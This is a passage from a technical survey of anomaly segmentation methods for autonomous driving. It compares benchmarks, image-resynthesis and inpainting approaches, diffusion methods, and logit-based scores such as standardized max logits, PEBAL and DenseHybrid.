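In 2021, using stand-in unknowns raised AP from about 50 to 85. High scores no longer require them, at least on RoadAnomaly21, where Mu and colleagues list an AP of 93.4 for Maskomaly, a method that needs no retraining. Maskomaly's development still involved some anomalies, however, since Yan and Elger describe it as relying partly on four outputs of a standard segmentation network that responded to anomalous objects in tests.

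Scores that one paper copies or reproduces from another can differ from the original. For RbA on the 60 images of RoadAnomaly, Mu and colleagues give an AP of 85.4, Liu and colleagues give 88.6, and *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) gives 90.3. The papers may have used different versions of the method. The differences are larger on SegmentMeIfYouCan. Liu and colleagues list UNO at 80.1 on RoadObstacle21, against 93.2 in the table above, and Mask2Anomaly at 95.5 on RoadAnomaly21, against 88.7. They do not state whether they used the withheld test labels or the few labelled validation images. Differences of two or three points between the leading methods therefore mean little unless the benchmark's own server produced both scores.

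### How much a score above 90 proves

The test sets are small. RoadAnomaly21 contains 262 labelled components. Even if a method found all of them and they were a random sample of what a car will meet, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about one in 90. They are not a random sample, because they come from photographs that people chose to put on the web. RoadObstacle21 has 388 components, but they come from eight scenes and from objects that the researchers had available. Chan and colleagues write that their data is not even close to sufficient to represent every type of anomaly, and that the benchmark cannot certify that a method is fit for the road.

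The benchmarks also overlap. Fishyscapes includes Lost and Found images, and about 32 of the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21 must come from RoadAnomaly, since 68 were new. RoadAnomaly has public labels, so roughly a third of the images in RoadAnomaly21's hidden test are already labeled publicly. Mu and colleagues compared variants of LARAD on RoadAnomaly, though this doesn't mean that they tuned it to the hidden test. Because of the overlap, good results on four or five of these sets are weaker evidence than they would be if the sets were independent.

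Despite the overlap, results on one set do not reliably carry over to another. PixOOD has an AP of 96.4 on RoadAnomaly but 68.9 on RoadAnomaly21. The method of Varghese and colleagues searches only the road surface. It has an AP of 51.3 on RoadObstacle21 but 14.6 on RoadAnomaly21, which is about what random scores would achieve. The team expected the low result because many objects in RoadAnomaly21 are not on the road. The same change can also help much more on one set than on another. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) extends Mask2Anomaly, which raises AP by 6.4 points on RoadAnomaly21 and by 23.5 points on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes.

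Pasted objects are a further concern, both in the test images and in training. On Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are pasted, LARAD has an AP of 98.0, UNO 95.8 and Mask2Anomaly 95.2. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the objects are real, their APs are 77.8, 74.8 and 46.0, respectively. Part of the drop must come from size, because the real obstacles cover on average 0.13% of the image. The drop would also fit the suspicion that networks trained on pasted objects learn to recognise pasting.

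A related concern for Mu and colleagues is that pasted objects teach a network to look for unfamiliar texture. Such a network may miss a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the lane because these are familiar from the roadside. They therefore moved background objects from Cityscapes images onto the road in the same kind of scene and trained on over 6,000 of the resulting images. With pasted COCO objects alone, AP on RoadAnomaly was 89.4. Adding composite images from a second source, KITTI-AR, raised it to 92.1, and adding the moved objects raised it to 94.1. The moved objects added only two points, but RoadAnomaly may understate their benefit because few of its objects are ordinary things in the wrong place.

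### ClimaOoD: more weather and more kinds of road

Most of these images show city streets or country roads in good weather. Liu and colleagues tried to widen the range with synthetic images. Their dataset covers six kinds of place (city street, highway, tunnel, petrol station, residential area and car park) and six conditions, from clear weather to fog and night. It has 10,230 training images and 1,200 test images, which the team selected by hand from the larger set.

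An image generator first draws a street scene from a text description of the weather and place and a map of where the road, buildings and other classes should be. A second network then proposes boxes for objects on the drivable area, larger near the car and smaller far away. The generator fills each box with an object such as a dog or a sofa, and a segmentation model outlines the object to make the label. This should avoid the mismatched light and impossible positions that come from simply pasting objects into a scene.

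ClimaOoD has two uses, and the evidence for the first, as training data, is fairly good. The team trained four methods on it and compared them with their original versions on Fishyscapes, RoadAnomaly and the two SegmentMeIfYouCan sets. AP rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the average gain across all 16 was 2.9 points according to the paper's table (its text gives 3.25). The gains were larger on the two older sets (4.7 and 3.8 points) than on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan sets (1.4 and 1.8).

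A further test measured how much of this comes from variety in the training images. On RoadAnomaly21, RbA had an AP of 89.4 with its original training images, 90.2 with an equal number of ClimaOoD images from clear city streets, and 91.3 with ClimaOoD's full range of places and weather. For RPL, another method that trains on outliers, the figures were 88.5, 89.8 and 91.1. Variety therefore accounts for about half of the gain, which is small. On RoadObstacle21, RbA did slightly worse with the ClimaOoD images than with its original ones, which the team attributes to the benchmark's small obstacles.

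The second use is as a test, and the results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report in their text that the average FPR95 rises from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in bad weather, but their table of results by place and weather shows much smaller differences. For every method in every place, bad weather raises FPR95 by 0.4 to 2 points and lowers AP by 0.7 to 2 points.

The kind of place makes a much larger difference. In clear conditions, UNO has an AP of 88.0 in car parks and 70.5 in tunnels, and RbA has an FPR95 of 35% in tunnels. RbA averages an AP of 51 on ClimaOoD, compared with about 90 on RoadAnomaly21. Part of that drop occurs because unknown objects fill only 2.4% of the pixels in ClimaOoD, compared with 14% in RoadAnomaly21, but UNO still averages an AP of 80.5 on ClimaOoD.

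The table is weak evidence that weather hardly matters, because the fog and rain are synthetic and the team preferred test images with clear labels, which probably favours scenes where the object is easy to see. The 85 real images of night and extreme weather that Chan and colleagues set aside in 2021 would be a more direct test, but Liu and colleagues report no results on them.

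## Image resynthesis: redrawing the scene and comparing it with the photograph

Image resynthesis, one of the 2021 baselines on SegmentMeIfYouCan, generates a new picture of the street from the predicted labels alone and marks the places where it differs from the photograph. Lis, Nakka and colleagues introduced the method in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019). Its anomaly score comes from these differences, not from the segmentation network's probabilities. The method can therefore still work on confident mistakes that softmax scores miss, because a wrong label usually produces a wrong picture however confident the network was.

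### One crate, step by step

Suppose a wooden crate lies in the lane and the segmentation network labels all of its pixels as road.

1. Segmentation produces a label map in which the lane is unbroken road. The crate no longer appears anywhere in the output.
2. A generator named pix2pixHD, which has learned from Cityscapes to turn label maps into realistic street photographs, receives this map and nothing else. It paints asphalt where the crate stands.
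3. A discrepancy network receives the photograph, the redrawn picture and the label map, and gives every pixel a score. The photograph shows planks and edges where the redrawn picture shows asphalt, so the crate's pixels should score high.

The second step works because the label map contains only known classes, so an image redrawn from it cannot reproduce the crate. Earlier methods passed the photograph itself through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and relied on unknown objects being rebuilt badly. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to return a slightly worse copy of everything, including unknown objects.

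The label map also leaves out a lot of harmless information, such as colour, so the generator may paint a red car blue, and its asphalt differs from the asphalt in the photograph. Subtracting one picture from the other would therefore flag nearly the whole scene. The discrepancy network instead compares the pictures using features from VGG, a pretrained image classifier, at several scales. It measures how well the two sets of features correlate at each position, combines this with features of the label map, and decodes the result into a score map.

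### Training without unknown objects

To train the discrepancy network, Lis and colleagues made examples of wrong labels from Cityscapes. They took the hand-drawn label map of a training image, picked some objects at random and changed each to a different, randomly chosen known class. The generator then redrew the scene from the altered map. If a car was relabelled as a person, the redrawn scene shows something vaguely like a person where the photograph shows a car. The network learns to mark the pixels inside the outlines of the altered objects, without being shown any unknown objects in training.

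This trains the discrepancy network to find wrong labels, which is a broader task than finding unknown objects. In one street scene, the weaker of the team's two segmentation networks failed to label some pedestrians, and the discrepancy network marked them. When the stronger network labelled them correctly, it marked nothing. The marked pedestrians would count as false alarms on a benchmark, but marking them would be useful to a planner.

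The method fails when the wrong label is nearly right. In one of the team's failure cases, the segmentation network labelled an animal as a person, the generator drew something person-like, and the discrepancy network detected no discrepancy. In another, it missed a load of hay that the segmentation network had labelled as vegetation. Lis and colleagues note that the system still registers an obstacle in both cases, because neither label is drivable. That is enough for braking but not for predicting motion. The hay was being transported, and a planner that expects vegetation to stay put would wrongly treat it as stationary, as Uber's software did with objects labelled "other".

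### The 2019 results

The team tested the method on Lost and Found and on RoadAnomaly, which it collected for the purpose. The method did better than two uncertainty estimates and an autoencoder built for road surfaces. Versions of the discrepancy network without the redrawn picture, or without the label map, scored lower but stayed competitive. So part of the method's performance comes from checking labels directly against the photograph, which needs no redrawing.

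The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic, which is the chance that a random unknown pixel scores higher than a random known one. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, reported 0.82 on Lost and Found, 0.93 when only the road counted, and 0.83 on RoadAnomaly. They rebuilt the method with better segmentation and generator networks, which raised the first figure to 0.93. But on Fishyscapes, whose real obstacles come from the same Lost and Found recordings, the rebuilt version had an AP of 5.7 and an FPR95 of 48%. This is the base-rate problem again. Lis and colleagues had conceded that false positives remained and would be a distraction in a real car.

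### SynBoost: adding uncertainty and void regions

Di Biase and colleagues' own method, SynBoost, starts from the different ways a segmentation network can mishandle an unknown object. The network may give the whole object one wrong class, split it into a patchwork of classes, or merge it into the background, as with the crate. Resynthesis works poorly on the patchwork. If a dog is labelled partly as person, partly as vegetation and partly as terrain, the generator receives a label map unlike any it was trained on and produces a smear that is hard to compare with the photograph.

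A patchwork is, however, where the segmentation network tends to be unsure, so SynBoost feeds uncertainty maps to the comparison network. One of them is

*D* = 1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the largest and second-largest class probabilities at a pixel. If the dog's pixel has 30% for person and 28% for vegetation, *D* is 0.98. If the crate's pixel has 96% for road and 0.2% for the next class, *D* is 0.04, and redrawing has to do the work. A second map holds the entropy of the probabilities. A third measures how far the VGG features of the photograph and the redrawn picture lie apart.

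SynBoost also changes the training examples. Di Biase and colleagues object that swapped labels imitate only objects that receive one wrong class. They also object that the altered maps come from human annotators, whereas on the road the maps come from a network and contain its errors. They therefore added Cityscapes' void regions, the parts of the training images that fit none of the classes, as examples of anomalies. The segmentation network's predictions there include all three kinds of error. The drawback, which the team acknowledges, is that the method now needs outliers for training.

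The last step takes a weighted average of the comparison network's output and the uncertainty maps. The table gives results on the Fishyscapes test sets. The outlier head is a second output that is trained on unrelated photographs and requires retraining the segmentation network.

| Method | Real obstacles: AP | FPR95 | Pasted objects: AP | FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis, rebuilt | 5.7 | 48.1 | 29.6 | 27.1 | 83.5 |
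| SynBoost | 43.2 | 15.8 | 72.6 | 18.8 | 83.5 |
| Outlier head | 30.9 | 22.2 | 84.0 | 10.3 | 77.3 |

SynBoost doesn't change the segmentation network, so mIoU stays the same. On the validation images with real obstacles, adding void regions to the training raised AP from 15 to 39, and adding uncertainty maps raised it to 58, with a spread of up to 9 points between training runs. Neither addition reduced FPR95, which stayed near 65%. The final averaging reduced it to 40% but lowered AP by about 3 points.

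Training on outliers does not fully explain the large gain from void regions. A segmentation network trained directly on the same regions, without any redrawing, did far worse, with an AP of 4.7 on the Fishyscapes obstacles even when scoring was limited to the road.

### Erasing obstacles from the road

That last figure comes from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020), which abandons redrawing the scene from labels. The method takes the drivable area as given, cuts pieces out of it and fills each hole from its surroundings, using a general-purpose inpainting network without further training. If a hole covers a crate, the network replaces the crate with road that has the texture and often the shadows of the actual road, whereas a generator trained on Cityscapes would produce asphalt like that in Cityscapes.

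The hole has to enclose the whole crate, because an inpainter that sees a corner of it can redraw the rest. Lis and colleagues therefore slide a hole of 200 by 200 pixels, in a context of 400 by 400, across the road with an overlap of 70%. They fill each pixel about eleven times and take a weighted average of the results. The weight falls from 1 at the centre of the hole to 0 at its edge, which favours holes that surround the obstacle. A nearby crate may be wider than 200 pixels, in which case no hole can enclose it. They suggest patch sizes that follow perspective as future work.

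A discrepancy network again does the comparison, but with different training examples. The team pasted small cut-outs of people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs from Cityscapes onto the road, and added noise and blur so the network would not react to every rough patch of tarmac.

The tests used the road area of Fishyscapes' Lost and Found frames and 160 new frames, 105 in daylight and 55 in snowfall. On the daylight frames the method had an AP of 84.7, against 34.5 for the 2019 method. In snowfall it had 55.3, against 19.2. Every other baseline scored below 3 in snowfall, including an outlier head that had reached 70.8 in daylight. This is the best evidence for redrawing in these papers, since the methods that failed had not been trained on road surfaces like these and treated the surface as the anomaly.

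The team then removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained.

| Version | AP, daylight | AP, snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| Scene redrawn from labels instead of inpainted | 69.9 | 53.9 |
| No redrawing: the network receives the photograph twice | 81.9 | 31.7 |
| No discrepancy network: plain colour difference | 15.3 | 28.8 |

In daylight, the third row seems to be evidence against the importance of inpainting, though Lis and colleagues read it as confirming that importance. The network with no redrawn image to compare with the photograph lost under 3 points, and it beat the version that redraws from labels by 12. It must have learned to recognise things that don't belong on a road from the pasted examples alone, so its training is a form of outlier exposure. The redrawn road matters in snow, where the network needs a reference for what that road looks like.

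The method also depends on an accurate road outline. On the Fishyscapes test frames, it had an AP of 91.3 and an FPR95 of 1.0% when the outline came from the labels, but an AP of 84.8 and an FPR95 of 99.1% when it came from a segmentation network. The network had assigned some obstacles to the background, so the method never examined them, and no useful threshold could catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. The team answers that a car will not drive into an area its software does not consider road. This is a fair argument about safety, but it means the method relies on the segmentation network to reject some of the obstacles.

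### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which now do much of the work in image generation, learn to remove random noise from training images and can then produce new images by starting from pure noise. Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, used one to edit unknown objects out of photographs taken off-road. Their method samples an edited image *y* for a photograph *x* with probability proportional to

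*q*(*y*) · exp(−λ‖*y* − *x*‖²)

where *q* is the distribution of the training images. The first factor favours scenes that look like the training data and the second favours staying close to the photograph. In their examples the model turned a vehicle into dirt and blended buildings into the sky.

The method uses no label map, so there is no earlier segmentation step that could label the object as part of its surroundings. But the model slightly changes pixels all over the image, so comparing raw colours gave an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.30 on RUGD, one of the two off-road datasets. The team therefore compared the images using features from CLIP, a model that links images with text, and averaged the differences over regions outlined by a segmentation model, which raised the area to 0.71.

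The diffusion method's lead over simpler methods is small. A baseline that generates no images, and only measures how far each pixel's CLIP features lie from their nearest neighbour in the training data, scores 0.705 on RUGD. On the second dataset, RELLIS, the diffusion method scores 0.57 and the best simple baseline 0.55. Jiang and colleagues report that their method outperforms all baselines on both datasets and both measures, but this is true only when the results of two versions are combined, because neither version leads in every comparison. They did not test the method on street scenes.

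Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, tested on road benchmarks, with a diffusion model that redraws nothing visible. Their method, DOoD, works on the feature vectors that a segmentation network computes for each patch of the image. It adds noise ε to a vector, lets the diffusion model guess the noise as ε̂, and scores the patch by

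−(ε̂ · ε) / (‖ε̂‖ ‖ε‖)

A perfect prediction of the noise scores −1, and a prediction unrelated to the noise scores about 0. The model was trained only on known classes, so its predictions should be worse for an unknown object such as a crate. DOoD sums the scores over 25 noise levels and averages the total with the segmentation network's uncertainty.

Galesso and colleagues also tried rebuilding the vectors completely and measuring the error, as a resynthesis method would. With the best noise level for each, rebuilding had an AP of 84.6 on RoadAnomaly and the direction score had 86.7. At the lowest noise level, rebuilding fell to 52.5 while the direction score stayed at 86.7. In a second comparison, a diffusion model that took neighbouring patches as input filled in unknown objects from their surroundings, so their edges scored high and their interiors low. Its AP was 67.3, against 84.7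 for a model that processed each patch separately. Any method of this family may share this weakness.

### Running time

Yan and Elger make the usual criticism of reconstruction methods, that they need a lot of computation and are less suitable for real-time use. SynBoost takes 1,514 milliseconds per image on a 2017 graphics card. A car at 45 mph travels about 30 m in that time, the same as the idealised stopping distance in the Tempe case.

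The complaint is partly unfair, because 1,256 of those milliseconds go to the segmentation network, which a car needs anyway. Generating the picture and comparing it with the photograph add 258 milliseconds, or about 5 m of travel. Di Biase and colleagues also built a version with faster networks that takes 175 milliseconds in total. But its AP on the real Fishyscapes validation obstacles is 36.0, compared with 55.1 for the full version, and at 95% recall it flags 46% of the known pixels. They describe their method as ready for deployment in autonomous machines because of this faster version, which is hard to accept with that many false alarms.

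Inpainting is probably slower. With holes every 60 pixels, a road of 810,000 pixels needs about 225 holes, and the inpainter must process context for each, which adds up to about 17 full frames. The diffusion method of Jiang and colleagues takes about 18 seconds per image, or 1.8 seconds with a faster sampling scheme that slightly lowers accuracy. DOoD avoids much of this delay because it can process all its noise levels in parallel.

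### Standing on current benchmarks

The 2019 method is now more than 40 points of AP behind the best methods on both SegmentMeIfYouCan sets. Results in this family can transfer very badly between datasets. Galesso and colleagues list JSR-Net, which rebuilds only the road surface, at 94.4 AP on RoadAnomaly but at 33.6 on RoadAnomaly21 and 28.1 on RoadObstacle21.

DOoD comes closest, with an AP of 90.8 on RoadAnomaly21 without training on outliers. Its AP drops to 64.3 on RoadObstacle21, where its FPR95 of 2.6% is many times that of the leaders. Galesso and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid of patches, which suits large objects better than small ones. SynBoost had a similar limit because its comparison network works at a quarter of the camera's resolution, so an obstacle 20 pixels wide shrinks to 5. Di Biase and colleagues list small objects among its common failures.

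## Standardized max logits and PixOOD: false alarms in pixel-by-pixel scoring

SynBoost combines redrawing with uncertainty maps computed from the segmentation network's own output. Many other methods skip the redrawing and score each pixel from that output alone, which is fast and needs no second network. Their main weakness is false alarms, because the output is also ambiguous at many pixels that show known classes.

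### Four scores for three pixels

A pixel on the edge between a parked car and the road contains some of each, so the network gives the two classes similar logits and about half the probability each. Nayal and colleagues point out that much the same happens in unclear parts of the background, where several classes each receive weak support. To fix this, they score whole regions instead of pixels, as the next section explains.

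Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* that a network spreads its probability over several classes when an input lies close to the boundary between them. Hard examples of known classes often lie there, but unknown objects may not.

Researchers commonly use four scores. The table gives their formulas, where *z*ₖ is the logit and *p*ₖ the softmax probability of class *k*, and their values for three invented pixels in a network with 19 classes. Inside a car, the logit for car is 14 and all others are 0. On the edge between car and road, both classes have a logit of 8 and the rest 0. On a mattress, road has a logit of 6 and the rest 0, which gives road the 96% probability used earlier. In every row, a higher number means the pixel looks more anomalous.

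| Score | Formula | Inside the car | Car-road edge | Mattress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max *p*ₖ | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Entropy | −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Max logit | −max *z*ₖ | −14.0 | −8.0 | −6.0 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(*z*ₖ) | −14.0 | −8.7 | −6.0 |

The first two scores rank the edge above the mattress, so any threshold that catches the mattress also flags the edge. Max logit and energy rank the mattress first because they keep the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards. Energy is a smoothed version of max logit and, with 19 classes, is at most about 2.9 below it.

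Edges matter because they contain so many pixels. Thirty objects with outlines 500 pixels long, each with an ambiguous band four pixels wide, produce 60,000 ambiguous pixels, about 3% of a 2048 by 1024 image, while the mattress might cover 2,000.

The example makes the last two scores look better than they are, since a real mattress could easily have a road logit above 8. Tian and colleagues compared all four scores on real photographs, using the same segmentation network.

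| Score | Lost and Found: AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation: AP | FPR95 | RoadAnomaly: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 38.2 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 40.6 | 15.7 | 71.4 |
| Entropy | 50.7 | 17.0 | 10.4 | 40.3 | 17.0 | 71.1 |
| Max logit | 65.5 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 70.5 |
| Energy | 66.4 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 41.8 | 19.5 | 70.2 |

Keeping the magnitude of the logits raises AP on all three sets but barely changes FPR95. The scores do much better on the original Lost and Found, where the evaluation covers only the road, than on the Fishyscapes version, where it also covers known classes elsewhere in the frame. The road is fairly uniform and contains few edges between classes.

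Image classification results are a poor guide to choosing a score for pixels. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) took methods for rejecting whole images and adapted them to single pixels, and the best methods for images were not necessarily the best for pixels.

### Standardising the max logit

A single threshold on the max logit also fails because each class has its own typical range of max logits, as Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) observed in *Standardized Max Logits*. Suppose that pixels labelled road have a mean max logit of 12 and pixels labelled train, a rare class, have a mean of 6. An ordinary train pixel with a max logit of 5 then looks more anomalous than the mattress, whose max logit is 6.

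Their remedy needs no training. They run the network over its training images and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the max logit for each class, over all pixels that the network assigns to that class. A test pixel with max logit *L* and predicted class *c* then has the standardised value

*S* = (*L* − μ_c) / σ_c

and its anomaly score is −*S*. If σ is 2 for both classes, the train pixel scores 0.5 and the mattress 3, so the order is now right. But the edge pixel, with a max logit of 8 and the label car, scores 2 if cars have the same mean and spread as roads. Two further steps therefore use the neighbouring pixels.

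Iterative boundary suppression marks every pixel within 8 pixels of a change in predicted class and replaces its score with the average score of the unmarked pixels in a 3 by 3 window around it. It then repeats this with distances of 6, 4 and 2, so scores from inside each region spread towards the edge.

Dilated smoothing then replaces each score with a Gaussian-weighted average over a 7 by 7 grid of pixels spaced six apart. The grid spans 37 pixels, wide enough to remove isolated high scores away from edges.

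Jung and colleagues measured each step on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| Standardised | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Standardised, boundary suppression | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| Standardised, smoothing | 36.0 | 15.7 |
| Standardised, both steps | 36.6 | 14.5 |

Standardising accounts for nearly all of the fall in FPR95, so on these images differences between classes cause far more of the false alarms at 95% recall than edges do. The neighbourhood steps mainly raise AP. Smoothing without suppression slightly raises FPR95, probably because it spreads the high scores of edge pixels to their neighbours. Smoothing and suppression both depend on standardising first. When applied to the plain max logit, they lowered AP by 1.5 points and raised FPR95 by 2.6, because they average values that are not comparable across classes.

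Rejecting unknown pixels lowers accuracy on the known classes. The team set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown pixels in the Fishyscapes validation images, applied it to ordinary Cityscapes validation images, and counted every rejected pixel as an error. The network's mIoU fell from 80.3 to 68.7 with the full method, to 26.2 with max logit and to 19.2 with maximum softmax. Max logit and maximum softmax would make the segmentation useless at this threshold. Even the full method loses almost 12 points on images where most rejections must be mistakes.

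On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test images, the method had an AP of 31.1, compared with 1.8 for maximum softmax. The gain was much smaller on RoadAnomaly, where AP rose from 24.4 for max logit to 25.8, although FPR95 fell from 65% to 50%. The team acknowledges that smoothing may erase obstacles as small as noise and that the result depends on how the underlying network distributes its logits.

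Tian and colleagues found that standardising max logits lowered AP from 65.5 to 25.9 on the original Lost and Found test set. They explain that nearly all the known pixels there are road, so balancing the classes brings no benefit, but this doesn't explain why it does so much harm. A likely reason is that the network labels some obstacles as a class whose max logits are normally low. For example, a box labelled wall with a max logit of 5 would stand out against road pixels at 12, but after standardising, its score would be typical of wall pixels.

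The method adds little time to segmentation. On a desktop graphics card, the segmentation network alone takes 60.5 milliseconds for a full-size image, and the complete method takes 75.0. Boundary suppression accounts for about 13 milliseconds of the difference.

### Maximising entropy on stand-in objects

All of these scores come from a network that has seen no unknown objects in training. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, applied outlier exposure to single pixels, which produced the maximised-entropy baseline in the SegmentMeIfYouCan tables. With *y* as the correct class of a known pixel, they minimise

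(1 − λ) · (−ln *p*_y) + λ · (−(1/19) Σ ln *p*ₖ)

where the first term is the usual loss on Cityscapes pixels and the second applies to pixels of stand-in objects. The second term is smallest, at 2.9, when all 19 classes have equal probability. The mattress pixel would contribute 5.7, so training on pixels like it pushes the network to take probability away from road.

The stand-ins were whole COCO photographs containing none of the Cityscapes classes. The team mixed 297 of them into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images in each of four training rounds and set λ to 0.9. On Lost and Found, the AP of the entropy score rose from 46 to 76 and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%. The network's mIoU on Cityscapes fell only from 90 to 89. With a weaker network, AP rose less (36 to 51) and mIoU fell more (80 to 76), so the choice of network matters a good deal.

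Training also raises entropy in some known regions. To remove the resulting false alarms, Chan and colleagues group the pixels above an entropy threshold into connected segments and describe each segment by its size, shape, and the average and variance of several uncertainty measures. They then use a logistic regression, which they call a meta-classifier, to keep or discard each segment. A segment counts as correct if it overlaps an obstacle by at least one pixel.

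The table lists error counts on the Lost and Found test set. Each row uses the entropy threshold with the highest F1 among those high enough to limit the mIoU loss to about one point.

| Version | False segments | Missed obstacles | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Entropy training only | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Meta-classifier only | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Both | 290 | 308 | 598 |

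The paper stresses the 52% fall from 1,242 to 598 errors. Most of the reduction comes from the meta-classifier, which removes 528 errors on its own, compared with 302 for entropy training alone. The classifier helps by allowing a much lower threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the trained network finds most obstacles but also produces 8,068 false segments. The classifier discards all but 290 of these, while losing 117 more obstacles.

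However, the classifier learns from labelled obstacles in the test set, because Chan and colleagues fitted it to all the other segments when judging each one. Lost and Found consists of video frames from 13 scenes, so those other segments probably included the same obstacle a moment earlier or later. The error counts may therefore underestimate the errors on a road that the classifier has not seen.

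### PEBAL: a price for rejecting each pixel

Tian and colleagues object to both parts of this training. Raising entropy on stand-ins can also raise it on trees and bushes, and a COCO photograph without any known pixels lacks the context of a street scene. Their procedure, AnomalyMix, instead cuts objects out of COCO images and pastes them into Cityscapes images. It is still in use, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

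Their method, PEBAL, adds a twentieth class for rejected pixels. For a pixel whose correct known class is *y*, the loss is in essence

−ln(*p*_y + *p*_reject / *a*), with *a* = *E*²

where *E* is the pixel's energy over the 19 known classes. Placing probability on rejection lowers the loss a little, but less so when *a* is large. Inside the car, where *E* is −14, *a* is 196, and rejecting the pixel completely would cost ln 196, or 5.3. On the mattress *a* is about 36 and the cost 3.6. Rejection is thus cheaper where the energy already suggests an unknown object. Earlier methods of this kind used one fixed price for every pixel.

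A second loss trains the energy itself. It penalises known pixels with energy above −12 and pasted pixels with energy below −6, by the square of the distance from the threshold. The car-road edge, at −8.7, would contribute 10.9, whereas a pasted pixel with the mattress's energy of −6.04 would contribute almost nothing, so training would act mostly on the edge, where the false alarm is. Further terms favour smooth energy maps. At test time the anomaly score is the energy after Gaussian smoothing, so the twentieth class affects training but its output is not the score.

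On Lost and Found, an added class with entropy maximisation gave an AP of 69.0 and an FPR95 of 8.0%. The energy loss alone gave 70.2 and 8.9%, and rejection with a fixed penalty gave 72.7 and 3.8%. Combining the energy loss with penalties that vary by pixel gave 77.2 and 1.2%, and adding the smoothness terms gave 78.3 and 0.8%. Training updates only the last block of the network, which has 1.3 million parameters, and lowers mIoU on Cityscapes by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

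The choice of stand-ins made surprisingly little difference. With about 1% of the COCO classes (a single class, sometimes one as unlikely as dining table), AP on real Fishyscapes obstacles averaged 53.6 over six runs. With 75% of the classes, it averaged 57.9. This is some evidence that the network learns more than the look of particular objects, though every stand-in was a cut-out pasted onto a street.

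The team acknowledges that RoadAnomaly remained difficult. PEBAL's AP on it was 45.1 with its main network and 62.4 with a smaller one. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* lists the 45.1 next to 95.2 for the leading method, OodDINO. *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) shows street photographs in which PEBAL misses an unknown object or flags known ones, although Liu and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate their own method.

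### DenseHybrid: two estimates that fail differently

A network can learn to separate known pixels from pasted ones directly, with an extra output for the probability that a pixel comes from the stand-in data. This output may fail on an unknown object unlike any stand-in. A model of how likely each pixel is under the known data sometimes gives unknown objects a high likelihood. *DenseHybrid* combines the extra output with this likelihood model.

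The likelihood requires no new network. If exp(*z*ₖ) stands for the unnormalised joint probability of a pixel and class *k*, then the sum over all classes is the unnormalised likelihood of the pixel, and its negative logarithm is the energy *E*. The anomaly score is

ln *P*(outlier) + *E*

where *P*(outlier) comes from the extra output. The unknown normalising constant drops out because it shifts every score equally. If the extra output gave the mattress a probability of 60% and the car-road edge 1%, the scores would be −6.6 and −13.3. The gap between them grows from 2.7 for energy alone to 6.7.

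Training applies the ordinary classification loss to known pixels, teaches the extra output to distinguish them from pasted pixels, and lowers the likelihood of the pasted pixels. Training a likelihood model usually requires sampling artificial images to estimate the normalising constant, which is impractical at the resolution of a road camera. That sampling is unnecessary here because the constant cancels between the known and pasted pixels.

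On the Fishyscapes validation images with real obstacles, the extra output alone had an AP of 42.9 and an FPR95 of 42%. The likelihood alone had 60.5 and 7.4%, and the combination had 63.8 and 6.1%. Most of the combination's performance therefore comes from the likelihood, although it too learned from pasted objects.

On SegmentMeIfYouCan, DenseHybrid had an AP of 78.0 on RoadAnomaly21 and 87.1 on RoadObstacle21. Its paper says this beats contemporary methods by a wide margin, but the paper's table omits maximised entropy, which had APs of 85.5 and 85.1. DenseHybrid has a clearer advantage over maximised entropy in false alarms, with an FPR95 of 9.8% against 15.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.2% against 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Nayal and colleagues add that the DenseHybrid team fine-tuned a different model for each benchmark and used several extra driving datasets for some of them, which makes the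 comparison less even.

A car must detect obstacles from far enough away to brake, so the DenseHybrid paper uses the depth data in Lost and Found to measure accuracy at different distances. DenseHybrid's AP falls from 90.7 for obstacles 5 to 10 m away to 85.6 at 40 to 45 m, and its FPR95 rises from 0.3% to 4.7%. SynBoost's AP is slightly higher at close range, at 93.7, but drops to 60.0 at 40 to 45 m, which is about the distance the Tempe car needed to stop. DenseHybrid adds 2.8 ms to a network that takes 60.9 ms.

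### What rejection costs the known classes

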